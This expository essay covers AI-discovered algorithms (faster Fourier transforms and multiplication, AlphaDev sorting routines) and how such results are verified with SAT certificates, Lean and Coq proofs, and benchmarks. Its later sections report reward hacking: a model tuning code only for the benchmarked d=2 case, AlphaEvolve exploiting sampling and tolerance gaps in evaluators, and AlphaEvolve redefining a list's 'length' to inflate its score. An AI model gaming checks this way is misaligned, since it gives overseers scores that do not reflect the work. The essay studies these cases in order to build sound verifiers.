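The Fourier transform turns N samples of a signal, such as a recorded sound, into the strengths of N frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the samples, so direct computation takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), published in 1965, takes about N log N operations and is used in phones and medical scanners.

In October 2026 OpenAI reduced the number of operations needed for a Fourier transform of N samples from order N log N to order N(log N)^(1−ε), with ε = 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, this would save about three operations in every ten trillion, even if the new method had no overhead. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the result amazing but of "absolutely no practical value, for now", and suggested that ε might grow.

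It did within seven weeks. On November 24 OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) operations are enough, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, and that every method needs at least a constant times N√(log N). *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the theorem counts operations, or gates, that each form a weighted sum of two values already available. The weights can be any numbers, however large or precise. The theorem doesn't count moving data, which takes most of the time in real FFT programs.

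Maier calculates the largest possible speedup for a million samples. The logarithm is then roughly 20 and its square root roughly 4.5, so replacing one with the other would make even an ideal implementation only four or five times faster. The paper doesn't give the constants needed to estimate how much of that speedup a real implementation would achieve. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

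The evidence for the theorem is strong. OpenAI published a Lean proof of both bounds, and Maier found that the formal statements match the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) cautions that Lean code written by AI needs further tests before it settles a claim. A blogger called Ikesan ran several such tests within a day. Ikesan rebuilt the proof in about four hours and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the test correctly rejected it. However, Ikesan had to patch the code by hand in four places, and used Lean's standard kernel rather than an independently written one.

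### Faster integer multiplication

Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2021) reduced this to n log n, and most experts believed that nothing could be faster. *Integer multiplication is at least as hard as matrix transposition* (Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2025) supported that belief by showing that if swapping the rows and columns of an n-by-n matrix of bits takes on the order of n² log n steps on a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, then multiplication needs n log n steps.

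OpenAI's October algorithm takes n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, with ε = 2⁻¹⁸², so transposing a matrix must also be easier than assumed in the 2025 argument.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) explains how the algorithm works in *What AI math is like*. Like earlier fast methods, it splits each number into digits, takes a Fourier transform of both lists, multiplies the results place by place, transforms back and carries. The new part is the transform, which arranges the digits in a grid with many dimensions, each of a different prime length, and works along all the dimensions together. This turns much of the work into large batches of a simpler operation, the Walsh transform. Computing these Walsh transforms in a large batch is slightly faster than computing them one at a time.

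Vitalik calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning its constant factors are too large for it to be useful at any practical input size. Even without them, the gain would be negligible. Halving the number of steps would require (log n)^ε to reach 2, so log n would have to be 2 to the power 2¹⁸², a number with too many digits to write out.

David Harvey, who knows the 2021 algorithm well, considers the size of ε irrelevant. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), he compares the gain with all the progress made between 1971 and 2021, which was a factor of log log n. Any positive power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows log log n.

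The checking was much less mechanical than for the Fourier transform. Harvey tried to read the paper, gave up, and spent two weeks asking Claude to explain it. By October 20, Harvey understood a small part of the argument and judged the result plausible. Harvey knew of no Lean proof, but wrote that one would greatly increase confidence in the result if an expert had checked the definitions and the statement.

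The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere. On that view, the practical value of these algorithms comes more from their proofs than from running them.

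## Sorting programs with exact correctness and measured speed

Counting multiplications gives only a rough idea of how fast a program runs. DeepMind built AlphaDev to search for fast programs more directly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes using it to look for better routines for sorting three, four or five numbers. Sorting software splits long lists into short ones, so it calls these small routines many times.

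### Building a program one instruction at a time

AlphaDev writes programs in assembly language, where each line is a single instruction to the processor. Its programs for sorting a fixed number of items need only three kinds of instruction. A move copies a value from one place to another. A compare records which of two values is larger. A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison had a particular result.

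As with AlphaTensor, DeepMind turned the task into a single-player game. The player adds one instruction per turn, and the game runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists. A neural network takes as input the program and the values it has produced so far, and guides a tree search for the next instruction. The reward depends on how well the outputs match the correctly sorted lists, with a penalty for either the number of instructions or the running time.

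| Items to sort | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, best human version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

DeepMind also tried a search that made random edits to a good existing program. This search found programs as short as AlphaDev's for sorting exactly three, four and five items, and used less computation.

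### Why 13 lists are enough

Three different numbers can come in six orders. Ties add seven more patterns, six with exactly two equal numbers and one with all three equal. A program that correctly sorts one list of each of these 13 patterns will sort any three integers.

The reason is that these programs only copy and compare the items. The lists 2, 1, 2 and 700, −5, 700 have the same relative order, so every comparison gives the same result for both. Every conditional move therefore does the same thing, and the items end up in the same places. A program that sorts one of these lists also sorts the other.

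This assumes that the program contains no constants and does no arithmetic on the items, that the integers fit in the processor's registers (the slots that hold values during a calculation), and that the processor works as documented. Without the first condition, a program could pass all 13 tests and still fail whenever the first item was 1,000,000.

The number of patterns grows quickly, to 541 for five items and 545,835 for eight. Sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparators that each put two items in order, need far fewer tests. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list, so 256 tests are enough for eight items. But the principle fails for assembly programs, where comparing and moving are separate instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2,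 1. They made the test of 0s and 1s valid for assembly programs by restricting when a program may use conditional moves. The restriction may exclude some good programs, but it let them search for routines that sort up to eight items.

AlphaDev also worked on VarInt, a routine that decodes numbers from a compact storage format, but the correctness check was weaker. AlphaDev's version was about three times as fast as the human one, but DeepMind scored its correctness on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses. Passing those tests does not prove that it decodes every input correctly.

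### How one instruction became unnecessary

AlphaDev's routine for three items saves an instruction by using the fact that two values are already in order. Call the first item A. The routine starts by sorting the other two, so that B ≤ C. It then fills three registers, S, M and L, with the smallest, middle and largest items. At first S holds A and L holds C. The older method continues as follows:

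1. Copy A to M. If C < A, put C in M and A in L.
2. Copy M to S.
3. Compare M with B. If M ≥ B, copy B to S. Otherwise copy B to M.

AlphaDev's version leaves out step 2. The table shows what this does to S.

| Position of A | S after step 2 | S if step 2 is left out | S after step 3, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A < B | A | A | A |
| B ≤ A ≤ C | A | A | B |
| A > C | C | A | B |

Step 2 makes a difference only when A is greater than C. In that case M holds C, which is at least as large as B, so step 3 replaces the contents of S with B anyway. The shortcut fails if B and C are out of order. With A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, it produces 3, 2, 3.

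Justine (2023) notes in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* that DeepMind compared the discovery to AlphaGo's move 37 in its announcement. The evidence for the sorting discovery is much better, because anyone can delete the instruction and rerun the 13 tests, whereas no check could establish that move 37 was correct.

The tests with ties are necessary. Suppose step 3 of the shorter routine copied B to S only if M > B, instead of M ≥ B. The routine would still sort all six orders without ties and pass 12 of the 13 tests. But it would turn 3, 1, 1 into 3, 1, 3.

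### Faster on which machine?

DeepMind translated its routines into C++ and offered them to libc++, the standard C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. LLVM accepted them in April 2022, more than a year before the paper appeared. Mankowitz and colleagues report that they cut running time by up to 70% for five items and by about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Their detailed results vary with the processor and the type of number:

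| Processor | Type of number | Change in time, 5 items | Change in time, 262,144 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 32-bit integer | −71% | −1.0% |
| ARMv8 | 32-bit integer | −61% | −1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integer | −70% | Not significant |
| AMD Zen 2 | 64-bit integer | −74% | −2.8% |
| Intel Skylake | Floating point | −71% | +1.2% |

Most of the gain probably came from replacing the old library code's branches with conditional moves, not from the missing instruction. A branch is a point where a program takes one path or another depending on a comparison. Processors predict which path comes next and lose time when the prediction is wrong. Conditional moves avoid the prediction. In the public review of the patch, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (marcogelmi, 2022), a maintainer concluded that the improvements basically came from this change.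 Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the conditional moves and the shortcut. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) had already generated branch-free code for short lists from sorting networks.

The review also shows how much the gain depends on the data. When a benchmark repeatedly sorted four items in the same order, the processor could predict every branch, and the new code did badly. On an ARM processor, the new code was 14% slower at sorting four values of a type that holds either an integer or nothing. The compiler had apparently not produced conditional moves for that type, and the reviewers knew of no way to force it to. LLVM therefore uses the new routines only for ordinary numbers stored side by side and compared in a standard way.

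The compiler also affects correctness. DeepMind had checked assembly programs, but the library contains C++, which a compiler turns into new assembly code on each user's system. The exact check does not cover that translation. The library's existing tests checked only that the output was in order, the same gap that let GenProg pass with an empty list. The patch therefore added tests that the output contains the same items as the input. The tools for the sorting library djbsort (2026) analyse the compiled program itself. They reduce it to minimum and maximum operations and can then verify it for all possible inputs.

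Even among branch-free routines, the fastest on one machine may be slow on another. In *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items*, a 2020 comparison, the best routine on one Intel machine ranked 15th on an ARM machine. Justine tested DeepMind's routines inside a larger sorting program on a recent Intel processor and found that removing them made the program about 7% faster.

Because timing is noisy, DeepMind timed programs on ten machines during training and used the fifth percentile, since interference usually makes a program slower. It used 100 machines for the final comparisons. AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated and relied on a neural network's predictions for the rest. It needed these predictions because length doesn't predict speed well once a program has branches. The correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98 for routines that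 sort a fixed number of items, from three to seven, but −0.68 for routines that sort up to five items, so longer programs of that kind tended to be faster. On a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev found a 29-instruction solution that ran faster than a human's 13-instruction one because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

A search can also tune a program to the cases that a benchmark includes. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes code for graphics processors that was scored only on cases where a setting called d was 2. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a tuned path for d = 2 and a general path for everything else. The program ran at 8.14 times the original speed on the benchmark, but at 0.90 times the original speed with d = 3.

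### Shorter programs and the shortest ones

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed that no program for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. They based this on a brute-force search over roughly 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts. Within two months, Neri (2023) published two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

The first program has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It puts the first two items in order and compares the larger with the third. If the third is smaller, it swaps them and repeats, which brings the number of instructions executed to 20. The second program has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes all three comparisons, combines the results into a number and uses that number to look up where each item belongs. The lookup requires a 24-byte table, which the instruction count doesn't include.

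Neri also wrote an ordinary C++ version that ran between 1.06 and 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's routine, depending on the compiler and processor. Recent compilers turn Neri's version into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's.

Both of Neri's short programs use instructions outside the small set that AlphaDev used for fixed-length sorting. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, presume that DeepMind's search was limited to that set, and they confirm its result within it. They allow only moves, comparisons and conditional moves for "less than" and "greater than". They leave out the six instructions that read the three items from memory and write them back, which reduces AlphaDev's 17 instructions to 11. Their exhaustive search found 5,602 programs of that length and none shorter.

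Ullrich and Hack proved that the shortest program for sorting four items has 20 instructions. They did this by ruling out every program with 19, which took two weeks. A standard sorting network already achieves 20, so AlphaDev could not have improved on the human version under these rules. For five items, they could only estimate the minimum, at about 33 instructions. Their method needed far less computation than AlphaDev to find programs. It found one for five items in 11 minutes on an ordinary laptop, while AlphaDev took about 17 hours on DeepMind's specialized hardware.

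They checked programs only on lists without ties, arguing that equal items can go in any order. But the faulty routine that turns 3, 1, 1 into 3, 1, 3 would pass this test, and it has 11 instructions, all of the permitted kinds. The test can therefore accept programs that fail on lists with ties, and some of the 5,602 programs may be wrong. The minimum lengths still hold, because any program that passes a stricter test also passes this one, and the search found no shorter program that did.

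Minimum length does not determine speed. The 5,602 programs all have the same length, but on a test of three-item lists the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest took 10.9. AlphaDev's took 6.7 and Neri's best took 7.1. When Ullrich and Hack put the routines inside a merge sort, which builds a long sorted list from shorter ones, Neri's was the fastest, but by an insignificant margin. The minimum length also depends on which instructions the processor has. With instructions that directly compute the smaller or larger of two values, sorting three items takes only eight instructions, and the resulting program is faster than any of the 5,602.

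For larger sorting problems, a solution can be easy to check even when the minimum size is far from known. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent's attempt in October to find a smaller sorting network for 31 items. The zero-one principle applies to these networks, so a program can verify one by testing it on all 2³¹ (about two billion) lists of 0s and 1s, which takes 8 to 15 seconds. The best known network had 180 comparators, and the proven lower bound was 141.

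## Computer proofs from the Robbins conjecture to certified search

A program can confirm that a sorting network works by running it, but showing that no smaller network would work requires a proof. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about sixty years, and the proof was short enough to check by hand. Later programs have settled other questions with proofs that fill hundreds of terabytes.

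### The Robbins conjecture

A Boolean algebra is any system that obeys the usual laws of "or", "and" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to imply all of those laws. With x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x", they are

x + y = y + x

(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Shortly afterwards, Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

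n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

"Or" and "not" obey this equation. The term n(x + y) means "neither x nor y", and n(x + n(y)) means "y but not x". Joining them with "or" gives "not x", and negating that gives x. It is harder to determine whether, conversely, every system that obeys the first two equations and Robbins's must be a Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not prove that it must, and Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem too.

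In the early 1980s Steve Winker showed that, to solve the problem, it would be enough to prove that every such system contains two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). EQP, a general-purpose theorem prover that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, proved this in 1996. It started from the Robbins equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x). It then substituted equations into one another to derive new ones, discarding any that grew too long, until it reached a contradiction. The successful run took about eight days on one processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

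EQP handled the first two equations automatically, so its proof did not show how it reordered and regrouped sums. McCune used the proof to guide a second prover, Otter, which treated those equations as ordinary axioms and wrote out every step. A separate program checked that version, and McCune verified Winker's results in the same way. Readers can accept the theorem without trusting EQP or knowing what else it tried during those eight days.

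### Turning a colouring problem into clauses

The Robbins proof is a short chain of equations. Mathematicians have settled some other questions only by searching through an enormous number of cases, often with a satisfiability (SAT) solver. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can be true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold.

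In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used SAT solvers on a problem for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (three whole numbers with a² + b² = c²) is all one colour.

Let x₃ be true if 3 is red and false if it is blue, and likewise for every other number. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the numbers 3, 4 and 5 must not all share a colour. Two clauses express this:

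x₃ or x₄ or x₅

(not x₃) or (not x₄) or (not x₅)

The first clause rules out three blues and the second rules out three reds. The 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825 give 18,944 clauses. If no colouring satisfies them all, every colouring of the whole numbers must contain a triple of a single colour.

The researchers first shrank the formula. If a number belonged to only one triple, they could drop that triple, because that number could be coloured last, in whichever colour avoided a clash. Dropping a triple may leave another number in only one triple, so they repeated the step until 14,672 clauses remained. They also fixed the number 2,520 as red, since swapping the colours turns any valid colouring into another valid one.

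They then split the problem into a million cases, called cubes. Each cube fixes the colours of some numbers and leaves the rest to the solver. For example, "3 red", "3 blue and 5 red" and "3 blue and 5 blue" are three cubes that together cover every possibility. A good split greatly reduces the total work, and many processors can work on the cubes at once. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores.

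A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. If 2,520 is red, every valid colouring up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red, and 625 and 7,800 blue. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, because 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. This last step is easy to follow, but only the computer search shows that the colours of those four numbers are forced.

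### Recording the search so that others can replay it

A program can check the colouring up to 7,824 in a second, but a bare report that no colouring exists up to 7,825 gives other people nothing to check. A solver that skipped cases because of a bug would give the same answer, "unsatisfiable", as one that had searched correctly. SAT solvers are complicated programs tuned for speed, so such bugs are a serious possibility. Heule and colleagues therefore had the solver record the clauses it deduced.

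A smaller problem shows how a checker replays such a record. Suppose we want to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that whenever a + b = c, the three numbers are not all the same colour. The numbers a and b may be equal. No such colouring exists, and the recorded proof needs only two lines:

1. The number 1 is not red.
2. Contradiction.

To check line 1, the checker assumes the opposite, that 1 is red, and then makes only forced moves. Because 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue. Because 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red. Then 1 + 3 = 4 forces 3 to be blue. Now 1 + 4 = 5 forces 5 to be blue, but 2 + 3 = 5 forces it to be red. The number 5 cannot be both, so line 1 is correct and the checker adds it to the clauses. For line 2, the number 1 must now be blue, and the same steps with the colours exchanged lead to the same contradiction.

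The checker doesn't have to choose which case to try next, so it can be far simpler than the solver. The DRAT format that Heule and colleagues used also allows steps that do not follow from the clauses, such as fixing 2,520 as red. A checker can still confirm that this step does not make a solvable problem unsolvable.

The full proof has three parts. One justifies the changes to the formula, another shows that each of the million cubes has no solution, and the third shows that the cubes cover every possible colouring, so no solution can lie outside them. The proof was almost 200 terabytes, too large to share, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte description of the cubes. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours, and checking the proof takes about 16,000 more.

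### What a certificate leaves to trust

A certificate like this removes the need to trust the solver. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things that people must still trust: the encoding of the conjecture, the program that writes the encoding, and the checker.

Researchers first built a checker and proved it correct, as *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes. They regenerated the Pythagorean triples proof, added details that made it easier to check, and ran the checker on all million cubes. Confirming that the cubes cover every case took 12 minutes, and confirming that none has a solution took 2,608 processor days, about five times as long as regenerating the proof.

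The encoding had still not been formally verified. Heule and colleagues had generated the clauses with a 19-line C program, which people could check by reading it. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*, wanted a proof with no informal steps, although they did not suspect an error in the encoding. They stated the original problem in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, and generated the clauses inside it. They then proved that any valid colouring of the whole numbers would satisfy those clauses, and that the simplifications and the division into cubes were legitimate.

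Only some encoding errors could have invalidated the result. If the program had left out a few triples, the formula would have been easier to satisfy, so proving it unsatisfiable would still have settled the problem. If it had included a false triple, such as 3, 4 and 6, the formula might have ruled out a valid colouring and made the result wrong. An impossibility proof therefore needs a formula that every genuine solution would satisfy, though the formula may also have other solutions.

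The Coq proof shows that a program can verify that the clauses follow from a formal statement of the problem. The 2024 paper was therefore too pessimistic about the clauses when it called the correctness of the encoding impossible to guarantee formally. But no program can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People still have to check that themselves, though reading a few definitions is much easier than reading 18,944 clauses.

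### Larger searches and verified encodings

Researchers have since used the same method on other problems and increasingly verified the encoding as well as the search. The table gives the computing time for the original searches, excluding checking.

| Result | What the solver searched for | Processor hours | Proof assistant verified the encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | A valid two-colouring of 1 to 7,825 | 35,000 | Yes, in later work |
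| Schur number five | A valid five-colouring of 1 to 161 | 123,000 | Not in the original work |
| Keller's conjecture, dimension 7 | A set of 128 compatible cubes | 202 | Yes, in 2026 |
| Empty hexagon number | 30 points with no empty hexagon | 17,300 | Yes, in 2024 |

Schur number five is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers 1 to n with five colours, instead of the two used above, without any sum a + b = c in a single colour. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) proved that it is 160. A valid colouring up to 160 was already known, so he had to show that none reaches 161. The proof takes up more than two petabytes, and Heule ran it through a checker that researchers had proved correct. Preparing and checking the proof took about 36 processor years, compared with 14 for the search.

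The proof also covers symmetry breaking, the step most likely to go wrong. Five colours can be permuted in 120 ways, so Heule added clauses to stop the solver from examining the same colouring 120 times. A mistake in those clauses could have excluded a real solution. Heule left only the program that generated the original formula unverified, because he considered its dozen lines of C simple enough not to need checking.

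Heule also counted the valid colourings of 1 to 160 and found 2,447,113,088. The count exposed a 17-year-old error in a figure that Fredricksen and Sweet had published without a certificate in 2000. They had reported that 309,408 of these colourings read the same forwards and backwards, but Heule found that their method gives 334,752.

In 1930 Ott-Heinrich Keller, who later stated the general Jacobian conjecture, proposed that if equal cubes fill n-dimensional space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. By 2002 mathematicians knew that this is true up to dimension 6 and false from dimension 8 onwards. *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture* (Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues, 2019) settled dimension 7.

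"The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture" uses earlier results that turn a counterexample in dimension seven into 128 lists of seven whole numbers, each from 0 to 2s − 1. Every two lists must differ by exactly s in some position, which keeps the corresponding cubes from overlapping. They must also differ in at least one other position, which keeps the cubes from sharing a complete face. The solver found no such set for s = 3, 4 or 6, and a verified checker accepted its proofs.

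People still had to check two parts of the argument by reading them. Brakensiek and colleagues had used a pen-and-paper symmetry argument to fix most of the entries in three of the lists, and they relied on earlier papers to show that such small values of s are enough. They tested the encoding by generating the formula for dimension 8, where the conjecture is false, and confirming that a known counterexample satisfies it. An encoding that wrongly excluded everything would have failed this test.

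In *An End-To-End Verification of Keller's Conjecture* (2026), Gallicchio, Codel and colleagues closed both gaps. They defined the conjecture in Lean in about a dozen lines and proved that the formula follows from it. They avoided relying on the earlier papers by solving the case s = 64, which does not need the shortcut those papers provide. This took 229 processor hours, compared with 29 for s = 6 with the same improved encoding, but the longer computation was easier than formalizing a lot of complicated mathematics.

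The empty hexagon problem asks for the smallest number of points, with no three on a line, that must include six forming a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that 30 points are enough, and mathematicians already knew that 29 are not. Their encoding records whether each set of three points, taken from left to right, turns clockwise or anticlockwise, because points can lie anywhere in the plane and a solver cannot go through their positions one by one. For 30 points this gives 4,060 true-or-false variables, which are enough to determine whether there is an empty hexagon.

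According to Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, the argument connecting these variables to actual points was only a sketch that relied heavily on intuition and left several gaps. They filled the gaps and verified the whole reduction in Lean. This included proving that the turning directions correctly identify which points lie inside a triangle, a step that researchers usually leave unproved. The proof was not trivial, because it had to connect the signs of determinants with the geometric definition of a triangle.

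The fifth busy beaver value, 47,176,870, comes from a different kind of search. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The value is the most steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. A machine that takes this many steps had been known since 1989, and in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no other machine of this size runs longer before halting.

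The collaborators enumerated all machines of this size, treating equivalent ones together, and showed that each either halts within that number of steps or never halts. No single method can decide this for every possible program, so they used several, each of which proves that machines of a certain kind run forever. They verified the methods and the enumeration in Coq. The Coq statement defines the machines directly, so readers don't have to trust a separate translation into clauses.

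### Language models and the Erdős problems

In most of these projects, experts spent a long time designing an encoding for one problem. Proof assistants can express a much wider range of statements, and language models can now write proofs in them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark measures how often the models succeed on open problems, using the 68 conjectures in Lean described earlier. Adamczewski and Bloom set it up partly because companies announce the problems their AI systems solve but rarely say how many they tried.

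Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose the conjectures in August 2026 from 652 open problems. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, within 72 hours of working time and the $300 budget. It can use Lean, other mathematical software and the text of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet access. A program called Comparator accepts a solution only if it proves the exact statement supplied or its negation.

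GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two conjectures, proving one for $247 and disproving the other for $218. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. When the cost of failed attempts is included, each of GPT-6 Astra's successes cost roughly $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem.

They also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought the number of problems it had solved to five. One of the additional problems concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has k members, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ᵏ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, but both cost too much to count towards the benchmark score. The cheaper one cost $405.

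GPT-6 Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems and solved none. These failures have no certificate and provide very little evidence about the conjectures, unlike the failed search for a colouring up to 7,825, which covered every case. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

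Most of the benchmark's Lean statements come from a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind and described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). It contains more than 7,500 statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Because contributors write and review a statement before anyone has a proof, whoever later announces a result cannot choose a more convenient version. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI also used a statement from the collection, with only superficial changes, for its proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time.

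Such statements are hard to write correctly. Contributors have repaired 291 that did not match the intended mathematics, and they found some of these errors when an AI system proved or disproved a supposedly hard conjecture with suspicious ease.

### Checking proofs that people already had

AI systems have also begun to formalize very long human proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a serious gap that took about a year to repair. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote it in 11 days.

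The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof, about 15,000 pages written by many mathematicians. Finite groups describe symmetries, and the simple ones are their building blocks, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem gives a complete list of them. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof, which dozens of AI agents had produced in 24 days under its staff's direction.

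Axiom Math's work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. Human readers had accepted those arguments for years, much as Hochster had accepted Dean's flawed proof of the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture. The finished version passed the check, so the theorem was correct despite the errors.

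## When the checker itself has errors

Passing a check is a reason to trust a result only if the checker is sound and the candidate cannot influence it. These two conditions fail most easily in evaluators written for a single problem, but in 2026 soundness also failed in widely used proof assistants.

### Conditions tested at sample points

Suppose the task is to find a function that is never negative, and the verifier tests it only at whole numbers. The function x(x − 1) passes because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive at every other whole number, but at x = 1/2 it is −1/4. A finer grid has the same flaw. If the verifier tests every multiple of 0.01, x(x − 0.01) passes, although it is negative between 0 and 0.01. A million times that function also passes, and it falls to −25 between those two points.

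Georgiev and colleagues saw impossibly high scores on the first problem they gave AlphaEvolve because of a similar gap. The problem was to find a function f whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself, the integral of f(x)f(x + t), is as large as possible for every shift t from 0 to 1. AlphaEvolve could submit any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical estimates. An extreme example of this weakness is a function that equals 1 at every test point and 0 everywhere else. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 0, but averaging the sampled values gives 1.

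The researchers would now allow only step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. A program can compute their integrals as finite sums. The overlap changes linearly as the shift t grows from one whole number of steps to the next, so checking only whole-step shifts is enough to find its smallest value.

Tolerances cause similar trouble. Another problem was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place. If two points are 10⁻¹² apart, their distances from any third point differ by at most 10⁻¹², so a verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would treat those distances as equal.

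### Exact and interval arithmetic

Terence Tao and his co-authors on the AlphaEvolve study found that writing verifiers without such gaps took considerable effort. One repair is to use exact arithmetic, although it is slower. If the coordinates of the points are fractions, the squares of the distances between them are fractions too, and a program can compare these without any tolerance. For a problem about where a function and its Fourier transform last change sign, they tried both a fast verifier they called leaky, which used rounded decimals, and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions.

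Another repair is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. Suppose a program must check that a function is never negative, testing every x from 0 to 1 at once. For x(x − 1), x lies in [0, 1] and x − 1 lies in [−1, 0], so the product lies in [−1, 0]. The program cannot rule out a negative value, so it rejects the function. For x² − x + 1, the same method gives [0, 2], which proves that the function is never negative between 0 and 1.

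This check is sound but incomplete. The function x² − x + 1/4 equals (x − 1/2)², so it is never negative, but the method gives the bounds [−3/4, 5/4]. Cutting the interval into smaller pieces doesn't help, because any piece that contains 1/2 still gives a lower limit below zero. Proving that the function is never negative requires a different certificate, such as its expression as a square.

The researchers applied the same caution to the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a list of positions. The evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time, because checking only the listed positions could have let the sofa pass through a wall between one position and the next. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa and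 found new designs for variants of the problem, including one in three dimensions.

The optimizer can even control parts of the measurement if every possible error counts against the candidate. In several problems, the researchers let AlphaEvolve choose how finely to divide an integral, which worked well as long as the score accounted for the worst error the choice could cause.

### A list that redefined its length

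*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe used AlphaEvolve in more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Reward hacking was a frequent failure. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its "length".

AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but a candidate program may still be able to affect how its score is calculated. When an evaluator written in Python computes the length of an object, Python can run code that belongs to the object. A candidate that returns a specially made list can therefore supply part of the calculation. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only plain data, such as a text file of numbers, and doing all the counting itself.

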